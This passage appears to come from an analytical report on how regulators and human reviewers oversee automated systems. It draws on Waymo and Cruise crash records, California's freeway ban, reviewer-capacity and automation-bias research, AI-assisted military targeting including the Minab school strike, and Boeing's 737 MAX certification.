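Waymo, which has by far the longest such record, counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The company calculates that over that distance its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury (841 fewer) than average human drivers would have had on the same streets, and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death (55 fewer).

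Waymo takes crash data for its own cars from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and data for human drivers from police records in the same areas. It raises the human crash rate to include the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that are not reported to police. It also weights that rate toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crash rates are usually higher in dense districts. The company has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and releases the data so that others can repeat the analysis.

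Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. The difference would disappear only if the human benchmark as a whole were more than five times too high.

Waymo has an interest in the outcome, so the independent study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, is a valuable check. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers took federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and reports in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had occurred. For each of the remaining 736 crashes, they decided whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted a crash in which an airbag deployed, for example, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left.

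Twenty-two percent of the crashes passed this test. Waymo's cars were in 89 of them, including 64 in which no human was supervising. Those 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles were 68 percent fewer than human drivers would have had. Allowing for chance in so small a count, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59 to 75 percent. The estimate also depends on the researchers' judgement about what people report, but even if they had counted twice as many Waymo crashes, Waymo's rate would have been 36 percent below the human one.

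| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction in injury crashes (Waymo) | Reduction in police-reportable crashes (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 4% *increase* |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | Not covered |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 68% |

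The two totals differ partly because IIHS included crashes that damaged only property. IIHS found an 81 percent reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

The studies' estimates differ most for San Francisco. Waymo's own crash rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold, so most of the variation in Waymo's reductions comes from the estimate of human driving. The studies also cover different years and kinds of crash. The gap between 90 and 35 percent therefore does not prove that either estimate is wrong, but it is a good reason to distrust any precise figure for one city. IIHS's result for Austin is weak evidence either way because the sample is small.

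The reduction in injury crashes also varied by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. They had 7 with pedestrians, instead of 93. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes with injuries, with 88 instead of 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and a careful car cannot easily stop another driver from hitting it from behind.

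Both studies compare Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk and tired ones. Waymo argues that this is the right way to measure the effect on existing traffic. It adds that nobody can directly calculate the crash rate of unimpaired drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. British regulators will have the same problem if they try to use crash statistics to check whether cars meet the country's "careful and competent" standard.

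Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, which is the most important limitation for the freeway dispute. The 82 percent figure is strong evidence about city streets, but it can't show that the cars are safe around a lane closure at 65 miles per hour.

### Why 275 million miles does not settle the death rate

Waymo's driverless miles must have passed Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million soon after June, but that figure assumes that the car stays unchanged and no one dies. Waymo has changed its software repeatedly, and people have died in crashes involving its cars.

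In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another vehicle struck the rider. Neither crash looks like the Waymo's fault, but both count in this calculation because the human death rate includes deaths regardless of who caused them.

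Waymo's published reductions imply about three crashes with serious injury or death through June 2026, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco, compared with 58 for human drivers. The number of fatal crashes is therefore probably two or three, although Waymo leaves a case unclassified if it can't get the police report in time. If two people died, the test needs about 578 million miles. Two deaths over 271.3 million miles are fewer than the three expected at the average human rate, but compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate.

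This way of counting is somewhat unfair to Waymo. The national death rate divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, whereas the calculation above counts each death in a crash involving a Waymo against Waymo's miles alone. Waymo points out that police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so studies that mix the two methods can make a driverless fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is. Correcting for this would improve Waymo's result, but two deaths would still be too few to provide strong statistical evidence.

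The serious-injury figures are more informative. Three crashes instead of 58 is too large a difference to put down to chance, so an assessor can reasonably conclude that Waymo's recent versions have, on average, been much safer than human drivers on city streets. How far that conclusion applies to the next version depends on the confidence φ that an update has done no harm. Before releasing a version, Waymo uses its own safety framework and safety case to decide whether it is safe enough, and does not treat the crash record as proof. California lets Waymo make that decision without a new permit.

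### The 20 feet that Cruise left out

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. In August 2023, the Public Utilities Commission voted 3 to 1 to let both companies charge for driverless rides throughout the city. On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. Fortune (2023) reports that the taxi braked hard but ran over her. It then tried to pull over as a safety manoeuvre and travelled another 20 feet, at up to 7 miles per hour, with the woman still underneath. The DMV said this may have injured her further.

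Cruise met DMV and highway patrol officials the next day. In its suspension order, quoted in VentureBeat's *GM driverless car subsidiary Cruise suspended by California DMV*, the DMV says that the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped and that Cruise did not disclose any later movement. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency. It asked for the rest of the footage, received it on October 13 and suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on October 24.

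The department's two main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The California DMV said the omission hindered its ability to evaluate the cars "effectively and timely". The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* set no end date but left the permit for testing with a driver in place, so Cruise went back to the first step. Two days later, the company grounded its driverless cars across the country.

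Cruise disputed the DMV's account, saying it had shown the complete video several times at the meeting, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that employees had tried to play the full video over a faulty internet connection and had not told officials about the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, which also omitted the dragging, and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

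It took the DMV 22 days to remove the cars, and ten of those passed between the meeting and the arrival of the full video. The fault in Cruise's cars was also hard to predict. Pulling over is usually a sensible response to a crash, and few engineers would think to test it with a person trapped under the car. Staged permission did expose the fault, but only when someone who had not agreed to take part in the test was seriously injured.

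The case also shows how much a regulator depends on the company's honesty. California now requires a recorder that stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds *before* a collision, but Cruise's missing footage showed what happened afterwards. The DMV can demand more video and technical data, but only if it knows there is something to ask for. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours. For incidents outside a traffic stop, the officer also sends a copy directly to the DMV, which gives it a source of information the company does not control.

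### The freeway ban

Waymo began having trouble on freeways within months of its first passenger trips there. On May 18, 2026, its cars drove into active construction zones in California. The company paused freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones, according to Potter. It changed the software and returned to the freeways in late July.

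In the first of the two incidents behind the November ban, on November 5, the three cars entered the closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In the second, on November 6, the other car tried to pass the highway patrol on Highway 280 in San Francisco. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that video of the second incident spread widely on social media. According to Potter, the footage shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

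In its November 11 order, made public on November 17, the DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had entered zones where construction workers and equipment were present. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesperson saying that this happened after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed incidents in May.

The order covers driverless testing as well as passenger rides. It doesn't affect city streets, where Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week. The company still tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their operating domain. The DMV has set no deadline for its decision.

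Waymo paused freeway operations in every area where it offered freeway rides. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, five of the company's 13 operating areas.

### Did the gate work or open too early?

Defenders of staged permission can point out that the fault was found before it hurt anyone. Six days after the Burlingame incident, the DMV removed only the part of the operating domain where the problem had appeared, so passengers kept a service with a good record on city streets. Requiring proof in advance for every kind of freeway closure might have delayed the whole service for years, and engineers might still have overlooked a police traffic break.

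But any human driver expects to meet construction zones on a freeway, and a company can set up cones, signs and arrow boards on a test track. The cars had also failed in this way before. Almost six months passed between the May incidents and the November order, and for more than three of them Waymo carried passengers on freeways with a repair that turned out to be inadequate. The lack of injuries is only slightly reassuring, because whether a car that enters a closure hits a worker depends partly on where the workers are.

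The second argument is more convincing for the July return to freeways than for the original permission. Before May, Waymo could argue that its cars had handled closures well in tests. After more than a dozen incursions, the company and the DMV knew exactly which ability was in doubt, so it could be tested directly.

By the rule of three, Waymo would need 3,000 varied encounters without an incursion to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one closure in 1,000. Ordinary driving would produce these encounters slowly. California's current rules, which the DMV adopted five months after the first freeway rides in Los Angeles, require 25,000 test miles before a company can add a new type of road. If a car met a closure once every 1,000 miles, it would meet 25 during that testing. Entering none of them would show, with the same confidence, only that it wrongly enters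 fewer than about 12 percent of closures.

Waymo could reach 3,000 closures much faster by combining staged closures, simulation and supervised drives, and it could repeat the test after each update. The DMV's demand for evidence about specific situations therefore suits the problem better than another mileage total would. The value of that evidence will depend on how many closures the DMV asks to see and whether someone other than Waymo chooses them.

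### Crashes without miles

Both withdrawals followed dramatic incidents with witnesses or video. A gradual increase in ordinary crashes would be much harder to notice, because regulators would need mileage as well as crash counts to detect it.

NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, but according to IIHS, they do not have to report their mileage or whether a human was supervising during those miles. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but its competitors do not. The researchers found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, which would be a poor record over 5 million miles but a good one over 50 million. They also found 10 involving Zoox, another robotaxi company. Without mileage data, they could not calculate a crash rate for either company.

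David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". The reports also contain hundreds of redundant records, and until 2025 companies had to include events as trivial as scraping the underside of a car on a driveway. Comparing the reports with crashes of human-driven cars therefore takes researchers a lot of work. IIHS's study covered crashes only to the end of 2024, and by the time it appeared in July 2026, Waymo had replaced much of the software involved.

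California used to have a similar gap at the commercial deployment stage, where it mattered most. According to a presentation by San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, companies had to report all crashes to the DMV while testing but not when operating under a commercial deployment permit. The DMV's 2026 rules require companies to report crashes involving deployed cars and, each quarter, the miles each car drives. Other states with driverless services get this information only if they also require it or the company publishes it.

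Some dangerous updates would show up quickly in the crash rate of a large fleet. Suppose an update doubled Waymo's rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. An analyst would need about 12 million miles of data to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at 95 percent confidence. Waymo's fleet drives that far in a little over three weeks, but the DMV might wait up to three months for the next mileage report. A competitor that drives a million miles a month would need a year, and by then it might have released several more versions.

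## Human approval of individual actions

California may wait three months for the mileage data that would reveal a rising crash rate, and those data cannot stop a particular bad decision. Only someone who checks the decision itself can do that, so many organisations require a person to approve each action. For example, a doctor confirms a diagnosis or an officer authorises a strike. Other organisations employ someone who can interrupt the system, such as a test driver. In both cases the person serves as a validation gate and has to check decisions many times an hour.

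### How many actions a person can check

Let *a* be the number of actions a system proposes per hour, *t* the minutes a proper review takes and *r* the number of reviewers. The gate has enough capacity only if

*a* × *t* ≤ 60 × *r*

Suppose a proper review takes ten minutes and the organisation has five reviewers, so they can handle 30 actions an hour. If the system speeds up and the organisation doesn't hire more reviewers, the time available for each review shrinks quickly.

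| Actions proposed per hour | Time available per action with five reviewers | Reviewers needed for ten-minute reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 minutes | 5 |
| 60 | 5 minutes | 10 |
| 300 | 1 minute | 50 |
| 3,000 | 6 seconds | 500 |

Even the first row is too optimistic, because proposals do not arrive at regular intervals. In the standard model of a queue with random arrivals and a single reviewer, the average proposal waits ten minutes if the reviewer is busy half the time and an hour and a half if the reviewer is busy 90 percent of the time. A gate for urgent actions therefore needs a lot of spare capacity.

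When proposed actions exceed reviewers' capacity, the organisation can let the queue grow, which slows the system to the speed of its reviewers, or let the reviews get shorter. Shorter reviews are tempting because they are hard to detect from outside. The log contains the same approval whether the reviewer spent ten minutes or six seconds.

Some actions leave no time for approval. A car has to brake within a second or two, so a supervisor can only watch and intervene.

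### Why supervisors miss errors

A person with enough time to check an action may still check it poorly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the people who supervise automated industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator the rest, including emergencies that nobody planned for. Operators then lose the skills they need in an emergency because they rarely practise them. Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task" when the computer decides faster than a person can or weighs more information, because the operator cannot follow its reasoning in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

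Controlled experiments support much of this. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer tick around a blank dial for two hours and report when it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16 percent of these double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

Rare errors are also harder to spot than common ones. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport screeners look for weapons. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

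If reviewers of an AI system behaved the same way, they would miss a larger share of its errors as it became more reliable. Suppose 10 percent of the system's proposals are wrong and reviewers miss 16 percent of those, so that 1.6 percent of all actions are uncorrected errors. If engineers then cut the error rate to 1 percent and reviewers begin to miss 30 percent of errors, uncorrected errors fall to 0.3 percent of actions. The system's error rate has fallen by a factor of ten, but the rate of uncorrected errors has fallen by a factor of only about five. That is still an improvement, and a good reason not to keep a system unreliable to hold its reviewers' attention.

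People also tend to follow a machine's advice when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid missed the event 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although their instruments showed it was wrong.

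Training helps people catch an AI system's errors, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was correct, radiologists at all levels of experience rated about 80 percent of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20 percent for inexperienced radiologists and 45 percent for very experienced ones. An experiment cannot fully reproduce a clinic, where a mistake could kill a patient. But these were professionals doing a familiar task, and many would have done better without the incorrect ratings.

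### The Tempe crash

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to avoid braking for false alarms, so the car began to slow and sounded a warning only 0.2 seconds before it hit her. Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies, and disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

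The operator had spent about a third of the trip looking down at a phone streaming a television programme, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. This suggests that the human gate failed because of inattention rather than lack of time.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, which gave the remaining operator more to do and left nobody else to notice the phone. The operator had the kind of task that Mackworth's volunteers did badly, on a route where usually nothing happened. Uber had cameras in the car but rarely checked the recordings to see whether the operator was watching the road.

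### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Military targeting is even harder, because enemies try to deceive the system, delay can be fatal and nobody can reverse a strike. The US Department of Defense sets its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023.

The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected.

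The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to approve most of them twice, before formal development and again before deployment. Developers must test the weapons in realistic conditions, and test them again if machine learning changes how they operate. A weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. The directive exempts some defensive systems, such as those protecting a ship from incoming missiles under human supervision, because an operator could not approve each shot in time. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need.

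These gates apply to weapons. A cruise missile that flies to a target chosen by a commander is not autonomous in this sense, even if software suggested the target. The senior reviews therefore do not cover target-recommendation software. The main protection against a bad recommendation is the person who approves the strike.

### Maven and 1,000 targets in a day

The Maven Smart System, from the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone footage, intercepted messages and other intelligence. The Pentagon used it to identify high-priority targets and help choose the weapons in the war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, according to senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's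 Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that average does not show how long anyone spent on a target. Military staffs work in parallel, and fifty teams could have given each target 72 minutes. They could also have done much of the work before the war, since officials had been developing targets in Iran for years, although Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* notes that planners reportedly added hundreds of locations in the last few weeks.

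Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small". Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, has said that people always make the final decision and that AI cuts tasks that took hours or days to seconds. Both can be true, because a commander can make every final decision and still have too little time to check most of them.

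### The Minab school

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ slightly. Munitions experts cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) say video appears to show a Tomahawk, a missile that neither Iran nor Israel has, striking a building near the school. The US military has not formally accepted responsibility, but Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which cites Bloomberg.

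The explanation of how it happened comes mostly from press reports citing officials, which attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) attributes similar conclusions to Pentagon investigators. The most detailed account, from the Los Angeles Times, appears in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. An analyst noticed in 2019 that a building listed as a naval facility had changed, and recorded this in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

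The role of AI remains in dispute. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reports. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said that people had made the mistake. Accounts also differ about Claude, Anthropic's language model, which was part of Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that it apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing them.

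The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. They might establish what role AI played and whether anyone carried out "target vetting", an optional step in which staff check the intelligence behind a target.

If the Los Angeles Times account is right, more review time per target might not have saved the school. Several reviewers who trust the same outdated entry will repeat the same mistake, just as two sensors can fail together in heavy snow. The reviewers needed independent information, such as a recent satellite image or a public map. A gate for individual actions therefore needs both enough review capacity and reviewers who can see evidence that the system did not use.

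The Pentagon used to employ staff to look for that sort of evidence. According to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), a programme that began in 2022 called for staff to map where civilians were before an attack, but the government ended it in 2025. The civilian-harm team at Central Command, which runs the war in Iran, shrank from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). The military therefore reduced its capacity for this kind of review while it increased the number of targets.

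*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites similar errors in Afghanistan, including a 2015 strike on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people. These examples show that bad intelligence and weak checks can kill civilians without recent AI, but speed can still make such mistakes more frequent. If one target in 500 has an outdated entry that reviewers will not catch, a staff that strikes 20 targets a day will make that mistake about once every 25 days, while one that strikes 1,000 a day will make it about twice a day.

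Reviewers also need to know when the software is likely to be wrong. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather its accuracy fell below 30 percent. The software has probably improved since then, and misidentifying an object is a different error from trusting an old database. But a reviewer with current figures like these could spend more time on the images the system handles worst.

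### When AI agents produce more than people can check

Companies that use AI agents to write software have a similar capacity problem, with lower stakes for each decision. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 senior practitioners in fields such as aviation, defence, telecommunications and banking. It cites earlier research showing that AI produces work faster than people can review it, and the interviews suggest why review takes so much work. At a company that makes crew-planning software for airlines, where AI writes 22 percent of the production code, a development lead described the "8 out of 10 correct" problem. Someone has to check all ten outputs because nobody knows in advance which two are wrong.

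An architect of driver-assistance systems said in an interview that methods for assuring safety were two, three or four steps behind deployment. Eighteen interviews cannot show how common these problems are, but other researchers have measured the extra review work. In *AI-Assisted Programming May Decrease the Productivity of Experienced Developers by Increasing Maintenance Burden*, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that experienced open-source developers reviewed 6.5 percent more code and wrote 19 percent less of their own after the arrival of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Faros AI, which sells tools for tracking software development, found a larger effect in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). Teams that used AI heavily completed 98 percent more code changes, but reviews took 91 percent longer.

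Longer reviews could mean that people checked more carefully, but a growing queue would also lengthen them. A software company can let code wait for a day, but a hospital or a military staff often can't wait that long, so the same growth in output is more likely to shorten its reviews.

### Ways to reduce the load

An organisation can reserve human approval for consequential actions. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) recommend defining in advance what a system may commit to by itself and how people can override it. A hospital might let an AI agent reorder gloves by itself but require approval to change a drug dose. If only 1 percent of 3,000 proposals an hour are consequential, the five reviewers in the earlier illustration again have ten minutes for each one.

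The drawback is that nobody reviews the other 2,970 actions. If one in 1,000 of those is dangerous, about three dangerous actions go ahead every hour. The sorting also relies on information that may be wrong. A filter that used the outdated target database would have treated the Minab school as an ordinary military building.

Another option is to review a random sample. Suppose the five reviewers check 30 of the 3,000 actions each hour. After ten hours without finding an error, they can conclude from the rule of three that fewer than about 1 percent of the actions are wrong. But by then the system has carried out 30,000 actions, and up to about 300 may have been errors. Sampling measures a system's reliability, but it doesn't stop most mistakes, so it suits actions that people can reverse.

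Sampling also requires good records. Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm in war, reports that the US military says it cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on machine learning. Without that information, nobody can draw a sample of AI-assisted strikes or compare them with others. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than in whether a person or a machine decides.

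A third approach is to let software do the first review and send only suspicious cases to people. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed actions are wrong, and the software flags nine of them along with 5 percent of the sound ones. People then check about 59 cases instead of 1,000, but one wrong action goes ahead without human review.

The Pentagon has moved in this direction since Minab. According to The Yeshiva World, the military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. People still approve every strike, and Maven cannot correct the official databases. Such checks could catch an error like the one at Minab if they draw on newer information. They can also worsen automation bias, because reviewers may treat the absence of a warning as evidence that a target is sound, as the students in the 1999 experiment did when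 their aid failed to announce an event.

As with run-time safeguards, the software that checks an action must not share the faults of the software that proposes it. A telecommunications architect told Bosch and colleagues that separate AI systems should produce the code and the guardrails, for the same reason that programmers should not be the only people to test their own work.

Whichever method an organisation chooses, it can test its reviewers by planting known errors among the real proposals. Airport security services do this by adding images of weapons to scans of ordinary luggage. The planted errors take up some review time, and the system must discard them before it acts. But seeing errors more often helps reviewers stay alert, and the organisation can measure the share they catch at different speeds. For example, reviewers might find 95 of 100 planted errors at 30 actions an hour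 but only 60 at 300.

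## Who does the checking: delegation, staffing and independence

Planted errors can measure how well reviewers work, but they don't fix a shortage of reviewers or protect them from pressure to approve. Regulators have both problems. An agency with too few specialists can make applicants wait, examine less of the evidence, or delegate the checking to the maker's own staff or a private body.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of delegation going wrong. The software that brought down two of these aircraft used no machine learning, but it moved the flight controls without a pilot's command, and Boeing made it more powerful after it had assessed the software's hazards.

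### How Boeing checks aircraft for the FAA

US law allows the FAA to delegate the examination, testing and inspection needed for a certificate to qualified private persons. Large manufacturers have a unit of their own employees who act for the agency. When one of these employees finds that part of a design complies with a rule, the finding counts as if an FAA engineer had made it. The FAA keeps some findings for its own staff and supervises the unit. For the 737 MAX, a single FAA office, the Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office, made the FAA's own findings and supervised Boeing's unit.

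Delegation makes sense because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone else and no agency can employ a specialist in everything. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, notes that most authorities delegate and that airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. The drawback is that the people who act for the FAA depend on Boeing for their salaries and careers.

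Spot checks by the agency only partly make up for this. If the FAA re-examined a random tenth of the delegated findings, any given flawed finding would escape review nine times out of ten. The agency can do better by concentrating on new or dangerous functions, but it then relies on the company to identify them.

### How MCAS outgrew its hazard assessment

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made its nose tend to rise in some conditions. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, a movable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

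Boeing first designed MCAS for a high-speed manoeuvre that airline pilots rarely perform. In March 2016, managers approved a redesign that let it also act at lower speeds, where the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect. In *Flawed analysis, failed oversight* (2019), Dominic Gates of The Seattle Times reported that Boeing's safety analysis for the FAA gave a limit of 0.6 degrees per activation, while the delivered aircraft could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees. The full nose-down range was a little under 5 degrees, and MCAS could activate repeatedly, so it could reach the end of the range in two unopposed activations instead of the roughly eight needed at the original limit.

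The international panel described this as a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one. It found that Boeing had not consistently updated the functional hazard assessment, which lists the ways a function can fail and how serious each failure would be. Boeing also had not identified how the new version might add to the pilots' workload. The company's safety analysis assumed that pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls.

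Boeing had evidence against that assumption. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator in November 2012 and found the result "catastrophic". A typical reaction took about four seconds. Boeing recorded the slow response in internal documents but never told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to.

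Boeing also tried to limit attention to MCAS. In 2013, its employees agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. According to the minutes, presenting it as new might have a "greater certification and training impact". An employee authorised to act for the FAA approved the plan. Boeing later replied that the team had decided to keep using the name MCAS. The committee accepts in its report that the description was technically accurate and that some documents Boeing gave the FAA did call the function new.

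On March 30, 2016, about three hours after managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The committee could not determine whether the Boeing pilot knew about it. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

Some Boeing staff raised the right questions about MCAS. In December 2015, an employee acting for the FAA asked whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, an engineer asked whether repeated activations were a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, but noted that a pilot fighting the system could end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017 with MCAS still relying on one sensor.

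On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew how to cut power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain left this step out of the maintenance log. The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and all 189 people died. On March 10, 2019, the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 people. Regulators then grounded the 737 MAX worldwide.

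### Capture or lack of staff?

The House committee's report blames Boeing for faulty assumptions and a lack of openness, and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight". It attributes the FAA's failure to regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the industry it oversees. The international panel emphasized resources and communication more. It concluded that staff shortages may have left too few FAA specialists on the project, and that some engineers in the Boeing office had little experience with key technical aspects. The FAA therefore could not independently assess whether Boeing's proposed checks on MCAS were adequate. The panel also heard reports of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the agency.

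The Democratic majority's staff wrote the House report and the FAA commissioned the international review, so each may be biased in a predictable direction. The difference between their accounts affects the remedy, because hiring more engineers does little good if their managers defer to the manufacturer. But both agree that the FAA never had complete information about MCAS, so a fully independent agency with the same information would probably have approved it too.

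The panel judged that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator is sufficiently involved. It recommended a review of the Boeing office's staffing, and it wanted the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA to be able to speak to FAA engineers without fear of punishment.

The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967, and for each new version it reassesses only what has changed and what the changes affect. The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this procedure, but that the procedure itself did not adequately cover the combined effect of many changes. A review process with the same weakness can approve a series of software updates that each look harmless but are dangerous together.

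Certification took nearly five years, and Boeing redesigned MCAS in the fourth. *C*, the time until a change makes evidence obsolete, can therefore run out before a product reaches the market. A gate can keep pace only if the hazard assessment is reopened whenever a system gains authority, including during the review.

### The 2020 reform and the aircraft that followed

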